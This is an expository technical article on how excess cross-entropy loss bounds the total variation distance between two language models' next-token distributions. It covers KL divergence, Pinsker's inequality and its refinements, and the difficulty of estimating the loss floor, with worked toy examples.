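# How Far Apart Two Low-Loss Language Models Can Be: From Excess Cross-Entropy to Bounds on Disagreement

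## Prediction loss, and what it means for two language models to disagree

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers so that it assigns more probability to what actually came next. Its loss measures how well it does this, and lower is better. The loss cannot fall to zero because writing is not fully predictable. For example, many names could follow "My sister's name is", and nothing in those words determines which one will. So there is a lowest loss that any predictor could reach, and a model that gets close to it must assign probabilities close to the true ones. Two such models must therefore assign probabilities close to each other's.

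It is plausible that two language models with low loss are close to each other. It is less clear how close they must be, or what "close" should mean, since people who say that two models disagree may mean quite different things.

### Tokens, contexts and distributions

A program called a tokenizer first cuts text into tokens, which are typically words or pieces of words. The vocabulary is the full set of tokens, usually tens of thousands of them. Given the text so far, called the context, the model produces a next-token distribution, which assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability so that the probabilities add up to 1.

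The true next-token distribution, p, gives the share of cases in which each token would follow if the source of the text continued repeatedly from the same context. It is an idealisation, and nobody can tabulate it because most long contexts occur only once. Arguments that use p therefore cannot depend on knowing its values.

A toy case will do for all the definitions. The context is "The cat sat on the", and the vocabulary has only three tokens.

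| Token | True distribution p | Model q1 | Difference | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| floor | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| sofa | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

### Cross-entropy and entropy

The loss on a single prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came. If "mat" comes next, q1 pays −ln 0.6 = 0.511. It pays 1.204 for "floor" and 2.303 for "sofa". These tokens come up half, three tenths and a fifth of the time, so the average cost is

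0.5 × 0.511 + 0.3 × 1.204 + 0.2 × 2.303 = 1.077.

This average is the cross-entropy of q1 under p. A perfect model, whose probabilities were exactly p, would have losses of 0.693, 1.204 and 1.609 on the same tokens, for an average of 1.030 under p. This lower average is the entropy of p. It measures how unpredictable the next token is for a predictor that already has the right probabilities, and no other set of probabilities achieves a lower average. q1 has a lower loss than the perfect model when the next token is "mat", but its average loss is higher because its loss on "sofa" is so much higher.

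The true distribution p is unknown for real text, so evaluators average over the text itself. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula, which sums the negative log-probability of each token given the tokens before it and divides by the number of tokens. In a long enough sample, tokens occur in roughly the proportions p gives them, so this average approximates the average over p.

### Nats and bits, tokens and bytes

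The figures above use natural logarithms, so they are in nats. Base-2 logarithms give bits, and one nat is 1/ln 2, or about 1.443, bits. The entropy of 1.030 nats is thus 1.485 bits, and the cross-entropy of 1.077 nats is 1.554 bits.

The choice between loss per token and loss per byte of text is more likely to mislead readers (in English, a byte is roughly one letter). *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) reports a loss of 0.446 nats per byte on recent web text for a 9.7-billion-parameter model from the Delphi family. Delphi's tokenizer turned the sample of 431,488 bytes into 87,683 predictions, or about 4.92 bytes per prediction. The loss per token is therefore 0.446 × 4.92, or about 2.20 nats (3.17 bits), which is the loss of a predictor that spreads its probability evenly over nine tokens.

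A comparison between two models can reverse when loss is measured per byte instead of per token. *Parameter Golf* (2026), a paper on a contest for very small models, reports that the contest's baseline has a loss of 1.2244 bits per byte, with a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens averaging about 2.4 bytes each. That is roughly 2.04 nats per token, which is lower than Delphi's loss per token. Per byte, however, the baseline's loss is nearly twice Delphi's, at 1.22 bits against 0.64. The two figures come from different texts, so they don't properly rank the models, but the reversal is due to the baseline's short tokens. Each one is easier to guess, but the same text contains more of them.

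*Parameter Golf* calls the per-byte measure independent of the tokenizer, as many researchers have. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) objects that the measure still depends on how many tokens the tokenizer makes per byte and how many bits the model uses for each token, so even untrained models get different scores if their tokenizers differ. For example, an untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over 1,024 tokens has a loss of 10 bits per token, or 4.2 bits per byte at 2.4 bytes per token. With 8,192 tokens, which average 3.7 bytes in the same contest, an untrained model's loss rises to 13 bits per token but falls to 3.5 bits per byte.

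It is safest to compare models that share a tokenizer. Comparing their distributions requires this anyway, since one model's probability for a token can be subtracted from the other's only if both vocabularies contain that token. From here on, the two models share a vocabulary, and losses are in nats per token unless labeled as per-byte.

### KL divergence

The model q1 paid 0.047 nats more than the perfect model. One can get this figure directly, by averaging the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities:

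KL(p||q1) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.3) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) = −0.091 + 0 + 0.139 = 0.047.

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q1. QuantEcon's *Statistical Divergence Measures* describes it as expected excess surprise, which is the average extra surprise from predicting with q1 instead of p when the tokens come from p. Individual terms can be negative, as the one for "mat" is, but the total is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal.

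KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because swapping the two distributions changes its value, here to KL(q1||p) = 0.040. It also has no upper limit, and it is infinite if the second distribution gives probability zero to something the first allows (Nobel, 2023, *Total Variation Distance and Kullback-Liebler Divergence*). If q1 had cut "sofa" to one in ten thousand and moved the rest to "mat", KL(p||q1) would be 1.35 nats, nearly thirty times its actual value, and it would grow without limit as the probability of "sofa" approached zero.

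### Three readings of total variation distance

Total variation distance (TV) is easier to work with because it runs from 0 to 1, is the same in both directions, and doesn't require either distribution to be the truth. Suppose a second model, q2, is exactly right in this context, so q2 = p. The table's two columns of probabilities then belong to two models, and TV measures how far apart they are.

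The simplest way to compute TV is to add up the absolute differences and halve the sum. Here that gives 0.2/2 = 0.1. In the altered case, where q1 gives "sofa" almost no probability, TV is still only 0.2, however small that probability gets.

TV is also the largest gap between the probabilities that the two models give to any event, where an event is any set of tokens. The models give "mat" 0.5 and 0.6, "mat or floor" 0.8 and 0.9, and "mat or sofa" 0.7 each. No set of tokens produces a gap above 0.1. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Markov Chain Mixing* proves that the two definitions of TV always agree. The gap is widest for the set of all tokens to which one model gives more probability than the other. Since each model's probabilities add up to 1, the surplus on those tokens equals the shortfall on the rest, so each is half of the total difference.

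The second reading concerns how well a judge who sees one token can guess which model produced it. Nobel gives the lowest achievable sum of the judge's error probabilities under the two models as 1 − TV, which is 0.9 here. If a fair coin decides which model produces the token, the best judge is right 55% of the time.

The last interpretation of TV uses paired samples. Suppose we draw one token from each model, and the two draws can depend on each other in any way that preserves each model's distribution. TV is the smallest possible probability that the two tokens differ. In the example, with probability 0.9 we draw one token from the overlap (the table's last column) and assign it to both models. Otherwise, we assign "mat" to q1 and "sofa" to q2. Each model's tokens then follow its own distribution exactly, and the two tokens differ with probability 0.1. No pairing can do better, because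 the two models' probabilities for some event differ by 0.1, and that difference can only come from draws where the tokens differ.

Engineers use this pairing to save money through speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes tokens and a larger target model accepts or rejects each one by a rule that leaves the larger model's distribution unchanged. *TVP* (Sharma, 2026) gives the acceptance probability as 1 − TV. Let q1 be the drafter and q2 the target. The drafter proposes "mat" with probability 0.6, and the target accepts it with probability 0.5/0.6 = 5/6. The target always accepts "floor" and "sofa", so the overall acceptance probability is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.9. When the target rejects "mat", it substitutes "sofa".

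### Why different samples need not mean different models

Two identical models can give different answers to the same question, so comparing their sampled answers does not measure the TV between them. If we draw a token independently from each of two copies of q2, the tokens match with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, so they differ 62% of the time even though the TV between the copies is zero. In general, independent samples from two identical models differ with probability one minus the sum of the squared token probabilities.

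Levin's *Coupling* draws the same contrast with two biased coins that land heads with probabilities a and b. The coins differ with probability a + b − 2ab if they are tossed separately, and with probability |a − b| if one random number determines both tosses. For two fair coins, these probabilities are 1/2 and 0.

In the three-token example, independent draws from q1 and q2 match with probability 0.30 + 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.41, so they differ 59% of the time. Two independent draws from q2 differ even more often, so this mismatch rate cannot be a distance between models. It mostly reflects how spread out the predictions are. *Trees from Marginals* (2026) notes that, in practice, a speculative decoder that samples separately from drafter and verifier and keeps only the matches discards tokens even when the two are the same model.

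### Top tokens and the margin rule

Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, removes the randomness, but two models that are nearly identical can still choose different tokens when the top two are almost tied. For example, a model with probabilities 0.401, 0.399 and 0.2 and another with 0.399, 0.401 and 0.2 have different top tokens, although their TV is only 0.002.

Near-ties like this occur in practice, even when a model is compared with itself. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran one small model on 100 mathematics problems in two 16-bit number formats, which round differently, and 59 of the outputs diverged. In the diverging cases, the median gap between the top two logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, was about 0.00001, and 30 of the 59 were exact ties. In matched cases without divergence,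 the median gap was about 5.9, which makes the leading token about 365 times as probable as the runner-up.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, found the same pattern when they changed only how many requests a model processed at once. The top token changed in 62 of 32,640 predictions, all of them among the 4.3% where the logit gap was below 0.05.

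A single changed token can also make two outputs look far more different than the models are, because each run then continues from its own text. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that over 90% of one reasoning model's greedy answers to a set of mathematics problems diverged at some point across computing configurations in a 16-bit format, compared with 2.2% in a 32-bit format. TV does not include these accumulated differences because it compares two distributions in the same context.

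Still, top tokens and TV do have an exact connection. Let a be the top token of q1, leading every other token by a margin of at least m, and suppose that q2 has a different top token, b. Then q1(a) − q1(b) is at least m, and q2(b) − q2(a) is at least zero. Add the two and regroup:

[q1(a) − q2(a)] + [q2(b) − q1(b)] ≥ m.

Each bracket is the difference between the two models' probabilities for one token. The tokens are distinct, so the sum of the brackets is at most the sum of the absolute differences over the whole vocabulary, which is twice the TV. Hence TV is at least m/2.

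In the example, q1 has a margin of 0.3, so any model with a different top token must be at a TV of at least 0.15 from it. Since q2 is at a TV of only 0.1, its top token must also be "mat". Using q2's margin of 0.2 instead gives a threshold of 0.1, which the pair just reaches, so that margin doesn't guarantee agreement. The larger margin therefore gives the more useful test. The factor of one half can't be improved, because moving 0.15 from "mat" to "floor" in q1 ties the two at 0.45, and moving any more puts "floor" ahead. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty reason in the same way about logits. The top logit can fall while the runner-up rises by the same amount, so they train for a gap of twice the numerical noise they measured.

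The converse does not hold. A model that gave "mat" 0.98 and the other tokens 0.01 each would have the same top token as q2, even though the TV between them would be 0.48.

### The argument in four steps

We therefore measure disagreement by TV in a shared context. The argument that low loss limits this TV uses p, which can't be observed, but its conclusion is only about q1 and q2, whose probabilities anyone with both models can compute.

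1. Each model has a small excess loss: its cross-entropy loss is only slightly above the loss floor, the lowest that any predictor could reach on the text. The excess is ε1 for the first model and ε2 for the second.
2. A model's excess loss is its KL divergence from the truth, averaged over contexts.
3. A small KL divergence forces a small TV, by a result called Pinsker's inequality, so each model is close to the truth in TV.
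4. Two models that are both close to the truth are close to each other.

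## From excess loss to KL divergence, and the problem of the unknown floor

In the toy example, q1 had a cross-entropy of 1.077 nats in a context with an entropy of 1.030, and the difference of 0.047 was its KL divergence from the truth. The same equality holds exactly for any model and any amount of text, so this step of the argument doesn't loosen the bounds. But calculating the divergence this way requires subtracting the entropy, which is the loss floor, and nobody knows its value for real text.

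### The identity

Take one context. Let p(y) be the true probability that token y comes next, and q(y) the model's probability for it. If y does come next, the model's loss is −ln q(y), which we can split by adding and subtracting ln p(y):

−ln q(y) = −ln p(y) + ln[p(y)/q(y)].

Now average over the possible next tokens, weighting each by p(y), since that is how often it comes. The left side becomes the cross-entropy, the first term on the right becomes the entropy of p, written H(p), and the second becomes the KL divergence:

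cross-entropy = H(p) + KL(p||q).

Finally, average over contexts, weighting each by how often it occurs in the text. The left side becomes the model's loss, L. The average of H(p) is the loss floor, E, which is the same for every model because q does not appear in it. So

L = E + average of KL(p||q),

and the excess loss, ε = L − E, is exactly the average KL divergence. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use the same equation to separate the part of the loss that a better model could remove from the part that no model could.

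Suppose "The cat sat on the" accounts for a quarter of all contexts and q1 is exactly right in the rest. Its excess loss is then 0.047/4, or about 0.012 nats. The derivation doesn't depend on how the model works or how it was trained.

### The direction of the divergence and the source of the contexts

The true distribution p comes first in KL(p||q) because the tokens are drawn from the text rather than the model. Low loss does not bound the reverse divergence, KL(q||p). If a model q matches p except that it gives probability 0.001 to a token that never occurs, and scales down the other probabilities in proportion, its excess loss is −ln 0.999, or about 0.001 nats. But KL(q||p) is infinite, because q gives positive probability to a token that has probability zero under p.

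Underestimating the probability of a token that does occur raises the loss much more. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) questions whether the loss should be infinite when a model gives such a token probability zero. That penalty is useful here because it means a model with low loss can't have badly underestimated the probability of any token that is common in its context.

The contexts also come from the text. An evaluator gives the model the real preceding text at every position, even where the model would have continued differently. In training, this practice is called teacher forcing, and *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* warns that small errors can compound when a model trained this way continues from its own output. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* describes earlier findings of this kind, in which the entropy of models' predictions rose and the quality of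 their text fell as they generated more. The identity covers only the contexts in the evaluation text, weighted by how often they occur there. Two models with low loss on human writing could still disagree widely about how to continue a strange passage that one of them wrote.

### What the true distribution has to mean

The derivation assumes that p exists, but counting tokens in a corpus can't supply it, because most long contexts occur only once. *Scaling Laws for Code* (Luo, Zheng et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with contexts of 4,095 tokens. Nearly every context of that length is unique, even in a corpus of trillions of tokens, so exactly one token follows it, and the corpus's own distribution gives that token probability 1. That distribution has zero entropy, so the floor computed this way is close to zero.

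If p puts all its probability on the token that occurred, the identity still holds but becomes trivial, because the KL divergence from p is then −ln q of that token and the excess loss is the whole loss. For a more useful floor, we have to treat the text as a sample from a source that could have continued differently. No data can confirm this assumption for a context that occurs once, but it is fairly weak, because any joint distribution over contexts and next tokens determines a p for each context.

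p also depends on what the context leaves out. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, treats the floor as the entropy of the output given the input, and attributes it to information that is relevant to the output but absent from the input. Someone who writes "My sister's name is" already knows the name, so the next word has no entropy for the writer. p is the distribution for a reader who has only the text. Majumdar distinguishes missing information that somebody could supply, such as a relevant document, from matters of taste that have no fixed answer. Adding the document to the context would change p and lower the floor.

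A model can therefore match p perfectly and still be badly wrong about a particular case. Corielli (2026), in *The Need for an External Observer*, demonstrates this with a mixture of two hidden regimes, in which even an ideal predictor of the text becomes overconfident when the text so far fits the wrong regime. Suppose two kinds of document look alike up to some point. Nine in ten are of the first kind, where "yes" comes next with probability 0.95, and the rest are of the second kind, where that probability is 0.05. Then p gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86. This is far too high for a document of the second kind, but a model that predicts 0.86 has no excess loss. Two such models would agree exactly even though both were wrong about that document. This doesn't contradict the bound, which concerns only how closely the models agree.

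### Why the loss has to come from fresh text

L is an average over everything the source might produce. The loss on training text can be much lower, because a model that has memorised a passage predicts each of its tokens with near certainty. Subtracting the floor from such a loss could give a negative number, which an average KL divergence can't be.

Evaluators therefore need text the models have not seen. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues took pages from an August 2026 web crawl, required each to contain a date between June and August, and kept one document per group of websites. They acknowledge that older quotations and boilerplate could remain. Any memorised passage would make a model's measured loss, and so its excess loss, too low.

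Even on fresh text, the measured loss is only an estimate of the true cross-entropy. The loss on a single token has no upper limit, so a few very rare tokens could in principle contribute a large part of the average. Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues argue in *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models* (2026) that a test-set score can therefore misstate the true cross-entropy even when the sample is large.

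How much this matters depends on how extreme a model's probabilities get. Consider an event that occurs once in 100,000 tokens. A sample of 87,683 predictions, the number in the Delphi evaluation, would miss it about 42% of the time. Even if the model gave the event a probability of only e^−50, a sample without it would understate the loss by 50/100,000, or 0.0005 nats per token, which is negligible beside the uncertainty in the floor. The small number of documents in that evaluation, 96, probably matters more, because tokens within a document are not independent. An evaluator can offset some of this error by estimating the floor from the same passages, since unusually hard passages raise both the floor and the losses.

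### One floor for each kind of text and length of context

The entropy of the next token falls, on average, as the context gets longer. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) write H_n for the average entropy given the previous n tokens, and assume that the gap between H_n and its limit shrinks in proportion to n^−γ. They estimate γ at 0.325 for machine-written short stories and 0.265 for Wikipedia articles. If the same law held at every length, doubling the context would remove about 20% of the remaining gap for the stories and 17% for Wikipedia. They couldn't compute H_n by counting, for the reason given above, so they used the losses of trained models, which can't be lower than H_n.

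If two models use different lengths of context, the right floor is the one for the longer context, because the floor for the shorter context could be too high for the model that uses more. The identity also applies to the shorter-context model, since it still makes a prediction in every long context, even though it ignores the earlier part. Its excess loss then includes the added loss from ignoring that part.

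The floor also depends on the kind of text. GLM-4.5-Base, an openly released model, has a loss of 0.417 nats per byte on C4, a collection of web text from 2019, and 0.353 on the recent web pages that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues collected. Both samples are cleaned English prose and were evaluated the same way. A floor taken from one sample and applied to the other could be wrong by several hundredths of a nat per byte, which is comparable to the whole excess loss of a strong model.

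Changing the tokenizer causes less trouble, because the floor per byte, unlike the floor per token, is the same for any tokenizer. A text and its token sequence determine each other, so they have the same total entropy.

### The effect of a wrong floor

Suppose we assume a floor E′ when the true floor is E. The excess loss we calculate is L − E′, which equals the true excess plus E − E′. If E′ is too low, we overstate the excess. The average KL divergence is then below our figure, so every later bound remains valid but is weaker than necessary. If E′ is too high, we understate the excess, and our figure is not an upper bound on the average KL divergence.

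In the toy context the true floor is 1.030 nats. An assumed floor of 0.93 gives q1 an excess of 0.147, about three times the real divergence of 0.047. An assumed floor of 1.06 gives an excess of 0.017, which is too small to be an upper bound on the divergence. The later steps are inequalities with some slack, so a bound on total variation computed from a slightly high floor might still be true, but it would not be guaranteed.

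An estimated floor has turned out to be higher than the measured losses of real models. In one comparison of two fitting formulas, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues held the floor on C4 at an earlier estimate of 0.4365 nats per byte, but on the same C4 passages they measured losses of 0.4304 for DeepSeek-V3-Base and 0.4174 for GLM-4.5-Base. With that floor, GLM-4.5-Base would have an excess loss of −0.019. The comparison concerned the shape of the loss curves and did not rely on the floor as a guarantee. For their main results on both corpora, they keep the floor at or below the lowest loss that any model achieved. But using 0.4365 to bound the distance between two strong models would have given an unjustified bound.

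Apart from sampling error, any model's loss on fresh text is an upper limit on the floor. The only comparable lower limit is zero, which always holds because entropy cannot be negative.

### How researchers estimate the floor

The usual method is extrapolation. Researchers train models of many sizes on different amounts of text, fit a formula to their losses, and calculate what the formula gives for an infinitely large model with infinite data. The standard formula comes from the work of Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, which readers know by the name of their model, Chinchilla:

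L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b,

where N is the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and D is the number of training tokens. The second and third terms shrink to zero as N and D grow, and the fitted constant E remains. Nobody observes E. It depends on the formula being right far beyond the largest model in the fit.

Luo and colleagues show how much the estimated floor can depend on the formula. They trained 117 models, with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters, on 2 to 128 billion tokens of computer code and measured their losses on a private codebase. The Chinchilla formula gave a floor of 0.2193. Farseer, a more flexible formula in which the benefit of more data depends on the size of the model, gave a floor of 0.0000008 when fitted to the same losses.

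The two formulas fit the data almost equally well, with average errors of 1.03% for Chinchilla and 0.82% for Farseer. Three more models, trained as a test, used more computation than any of the 117. The best of these had a loss of 0.2538, so its excess loss is 0.034 under one formula and 0.254, more than seven times as much, under the other.

Farseer did better in that test, missing the three losses by 0.1% to 1.0%, while Chinchilla overestimated all three by 1.7% to 3.5%. This suggests that Chinchilla's floor of 0.2193 may be too high. With infinite data but only 2.27 billion parameters, the Farseer formula gives a loss of about 0.196, which is already below that floor.

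The floor for code need not be near zero. Luo and colleagues' argument about unique contexts supports a near-zero floor, but only for a corpus that the model could have memorised. The uniqueness of a file's contexts doesn't help a predictor that has never seen the file. Majumdar also gives a reason to expect a positive floor, which is that many programs satisfy the same specification. They differ in variable names, formatting and choice of algorithm, so the tokens remain uncertain even when the task is completely clear.

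Other evidence points to an error in the opposite direction. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) discusses recent findings that the loss falls more slowly at very large scales than the usual power law predicts. The three code models in the test, by contrast, did better than the Chinchilla formula predicted, so no simple correction would work for every extrapolated floor.

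### A recent estimate for web text

The most careful recent estimate comes from Ravanbakhsh and colleagues. They used the average losses of 28 groups of models from five families, all on the same recent web passages, and assumed a single floor for all of them but a different rate of improvement with size for each family. They also measured the disagreement within each group and fitted a separate power law to it. The best fit put the floor at 0.31727 nats per byte.

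To see how tightly the data constrained this number, they tried other floors, refitted the remaining constants each time, and kept every floor whose squared error was within about 26% of the minimum. These floors ranged from 0.26019 to 0.35190. They then lowered the top of the range to 0.33373 because two released models had already gone below the original limit, Kimi-K2-Base with a loss of 0.34023 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base with 0.33373. They call this a sensitivity range, not a confidence interval, because the weights in the fit do not reflect the actual measurement errors. The range also assumes that the fitted law has the right form, and the code models show how much that assumption can matter.

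The floor matters far more for good models than for poor ones. The table below gives the excess loss, in nats per byte, of five models on this text under the lowest, best-fitting and highest floors. The figures for Pythia and Delphi are averages over several training runs.

| Model | Loss | Excess, floor 0.260 | Excess, floor 0.317 | Excess, floor 0.334 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 14 million parameters | 0.915 | 0.654 | 0.597 | 0.581 |
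| Delphi, 9.7 billion | 0.446 | 0.186 | 0.129 | 0.113 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 0.395 | 0.135 | 0.078 | 0.061 |
| Kimi-K2-Base | 0.340 | 0.080 | 0.023 | 0.006 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | 0.334 | 0.074 | 0.016 | 0 |

The choice of floor changes the excess by about an eighth for the small Pythia model, but by a factor of twelve for Kimi-K2-Base. The excess for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base is zero under the highest floor because that floor is the model's own loss, so the zero is not evidence that the model is perfect. The argument from loss to agreement is therefore least certain for the best models, where it should be most interesting.

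Ravanbakhsh and colleagues separately estimated the floor for a family of small models that predict one byte at a time and read at most 512 bytes. The test text consisted of web pages selected for educational quality. They extrapolated from the losses of larger public models with equally short contexts and got a floor of 0.5933 bits per byte. The lowest loss any model reached was 0.6376, by Kimi-K2-Base. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, which had the lower loss on the recent web pages, reached 0.6820. The extrapolated floor is 0.411 nats per byte, well above the 0.317 for recent web pages. The two figures come from different text and different context lengths, so we can't tell which difference is responsible for the gap.

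We can't infer the floor from a good model's own uncertainty. A model is calibrated if, whenever it assigns some set of probabilities, the tokens that follow occur in those proportions. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues show that the average entropy of a calibrated model's predictions equals its loss, however far that loss is above the floor. For example, a model that ignores the context and always predicts each token at its overall frequency in the language is perfectly calibrated but predicts very poorly.

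We can calculate the floor exactly when a language model generated the text, because p is then that model's own probabilities and E is their average entropy. For real text, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use a stronger model's probabilities in place of p to estimate the excess loss in individual contexts. Their estimate depends on which stronger model they choose, and it leaves out any errors that the two models share.

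The bounds that follow use excess loss per token. Delphi's tokenizer averages 4.92 bytes per prediction, so an excess of 0.129 nats per byte is about 0.63 nats per token. Over the range of floors, the excess runs from 0.55 to 0.92 nats per token. With a floor of zero, the only one that needs no extrapolation, the excess is the entire loss, 2.20. The best guess is therefore 0.63, but a guarantee requires at least 0.92, and even that relies on the fitted law. When comparing two models, one can instead replace the unknown floor with the loss of a model that pools their predictions.

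## From KL divergence to total variation, and the cost of the square root

Excess loss is an average KL divergence, and it is hard to tell from a figure such as 0.63 nats how many percentage points a model's probabilities are off by. Total variation distance measures exactly that. To get from one to the other, take a single context, with true distribution p and one model's distribution q. Pinsker's inequality then holds for every p and q:

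TV(p, q) ≤ √(KL(p||q)/2).

In the toy context, q1 has a KL divergence of 0.047 nats from p, so its TV from p is at most √0.0237 = 0.154. The actual TV is 0.1.

The divergence must be in nats, so a figure in bits has to be multiplied by 0.693 first. Many authors omit the factor of 1/2 from their definition of total variation, so their distance V runs from 0 to 2 and the inequality becomes KL ≥ V²/2. Berend, Harremoës and Kontorovich (2018) use this form in *Minimum KL-divergence on complements of L_1 balls*. They call the name "Pinsker's inequality" a bit of a misattribution, since Csiszár and Kullback published the explicit form in 1967.

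TV is the same in both directions, so the inequality also holds with KL(q||p) on the right. For q1 that would lower the limit slightly, to 0.142, but a model's loss only gives us KL(p||q).

### Merging tokens into two outcomes

The proof first reduces a vocabulary of any size to two outcomes. Let A be the set of tokens y to which the model gives too little probability, meaning p(y) > q(y). Let a be the true probability of A and b the model's. No set has a larger difference between its two probabilities, so TV = a − b. Merging all the tokens in A into one outcome and all the others into a second therefore leaves the TV unchanged.

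Merging can only lower the KL divergence. For a token y in A, write p(y) = a · p_A(y) and q(y) = b · q_A(y), where p_A and q_A are the probabilities within A, rescaled to add up to 1. Then

ln[p(y)/q(y)] = ln(a/b) + ln[p_A(y)/q_A(y)].

The same split works for the remaining tokens, which we can call B. Averaging over p gives

KL(p||q) = kl(a, b) + a · KL(p_A||q_A) + (1 − a) · KL(p_B||q_B),

where kl(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln[(1 − a)/(1 − b)] is the divergence between the two merged distributions. The last two terms are KL divergences with positive weights, so they cannot be negative, and KL(p||q) ≥ kl(a, b).

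For q1, the only underestimated token is "sofa", so a = 0.2 and b = 0.1. The merged divergence is 0.0444, and the error in dividing probability between "mat" and "floor" adds 0.8 × 0.0038 = 0.0031, for a total of 0.0475. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz, 2018) uses the general version of this step, the data-processing inequality. By this inequality, no transformation of the data can make two distributions easier to tell apart.

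### The two-outcome case

It remains to show that kl(a, b) ≥ 2(a − b)². Hold a fixed, and let the model's probability for the merged outcome, t, rise from b to a. The divergence falls to zero on the way, because at t = a the two distributions are equal. Its slope is

−a/t + (1 − a)/(1 − t) = −(a − t)/[t(1 − t)].

Adding up the whole fall recovers the divergence we started with:

kl(a, b) = ∫ (a − t)/[t(1 − t)] dt, for t from b to a.

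The product t(1 − t) is at most 1/4, with equality at t = 1/2. The integrand is therefore at least 4(a − t), which integrates to 2(a − b)². So KL(p||q) ≥ kl(a, b) ≥ 2·TV², which is Pinsker's inequality squared and rearranged. If b is zero, the divergence is infinite and the bound holds trivially.

### Why there is a square root

The cross-entropy is at its minimum when q = p. Near a minimum a curve is almost flat, so a small error in the probabilities costs very little extra loss. To see how little, write q(y) = p(y) + d(y), where the differences d add up to zero, and expand the logarithm:

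KL(p||q) = −Σ p ln(1 + d/p) ≈ −Σ d + ½ Σ d²/p = ½ Σ d²/p.

The linear terms in the KL divergence cancel because the differences add up to zero, which leaves only the squares. TV is ½ Σ|d|, so halving every difference halves the TV but divides the KL divergence by about four.

The toy model shows the approximation improving as the errors shrink. Its differences are +0.1 for "mat" and −0.1 for "sofa".

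| Size of the two differences | KL | ½ Σ d²/p | TV | Pinsker's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0475 | 0.0350 | 0.10 | 0.154 |
| 0.05 | 0.0099 | 0.0088 | 0.05 | 0.070 |
| 0.01 | 0.00036 | 0.00035 | 0.01 | 0.013 |

In *On f-Divergences*, Sason (2018) studies a large family of divergences that, like KL divergence, are approximately a weighted sum of squared differences when the two distributions are close.

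No bound of the form TV ≤ C × KL can hold for all distributions, however large the constant C. If a coin is fair and a model's probability of heads is off by a small t, TV is t and KL is about 2t², so the ratio of TV to KL is about 1/(2t). This ratio is about 5 when t is 0.1 and 500 when t is 0.001.

### Where the bound is tight and where it is loose

Suppose two tokens are equally likely and the model gives them probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The KL divergence is 0.0204, the TV is 0.1, and Pinsker's bound is 0.101. The bound is nearly tight because t runs from 0.4 to 0.5 in the integral, where t(1 − t) is between 0.24 and 0.25.

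Suppose a token has true probability 0.01, and a model gives it 0.001 and scales up all the other tokens in proportion. The KL divergence is 0.0141 and the bound is 0.084, but the TV is 0.009, so the bound is about nine times too large. All of the excess comes from replacing 1/[t(1 − t)] with 4, when it is between 101 and 1,001 for t from 0.001 to 0.01. Merging adds nothing, because the other tokens keep their correct relative probabilities, so the two extra terms in the merging identity are zero.

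The bound gets looser as the token gets rarer. If a token has a small true probability r and the model gives it r/10, the KL divergence is about 1.40r and the TV is 0.9r. Both shrink in proportion to r, but the bound shrinks only as √r. At r = 0.0001, the bound is about 93 times the actual TV.

The square root is unavoidable in general, as the coin example shows, but the bound is very loose for a model whose only error is to give rare tokens too little probability. That error can add a good deal to the loss while barely changing the TV.

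### A refinement for rare events

The proof already contains a better inequality for this case. Split the factor that we replaced by 4:

1/[t(1 − t)] = 1/t + 1/(1 − t).

As t runs from b to a, 1/t is at least 1/a and 1/(1 − t) is at least 1/(1 − b). Using these values in the integral gives

KL(p||q) ≥ (TV²/2) × [1/a + 1/(1 − b)].

Dropping the second term, which matters little when a is small, gives TV ≤ √(2a·KL). For the token with probability 0.01, the bound falls from 0.084 to 0.017, less than twice the actual TV of 0.009.

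Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, calls this the refined Pinsker's inequality and uses it to bound the model's probability for a single event. If the KL divergence is at most k and an event has true probability p, the model's probability for it lies between p − √(2pk) and p + √(2pk) + 2k. For example, if an event has true probability 0.01 in a context where the divergence is 0.001, the model must give it a probability between 0.0055 and 0.0165. Pinsker's inequality only guarantees that this probability is less than 0.033.

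The difficulty in using this is that it requires true probabilities, which nobody has. Gerchinovitz and colleagues give a short proof of a version, due to Ordentlich and Weinberger, that needs only the model's. For an event with model probability b, the constant 2 in kl(a, b) ≥ 2(a − b)² becomes

φ(b) = ln[(1 − b)/b]/(1 − 2b),

which is 2 at b = 1/2 and larger everywhere else. At b = 0.001 it is 6.9, and the bound on the rare token is 0.045. That is about half of Pinsker's 0.084 but still five times the truth. No larger constant would do, since it has to cover every possible true probability, including 0.999.

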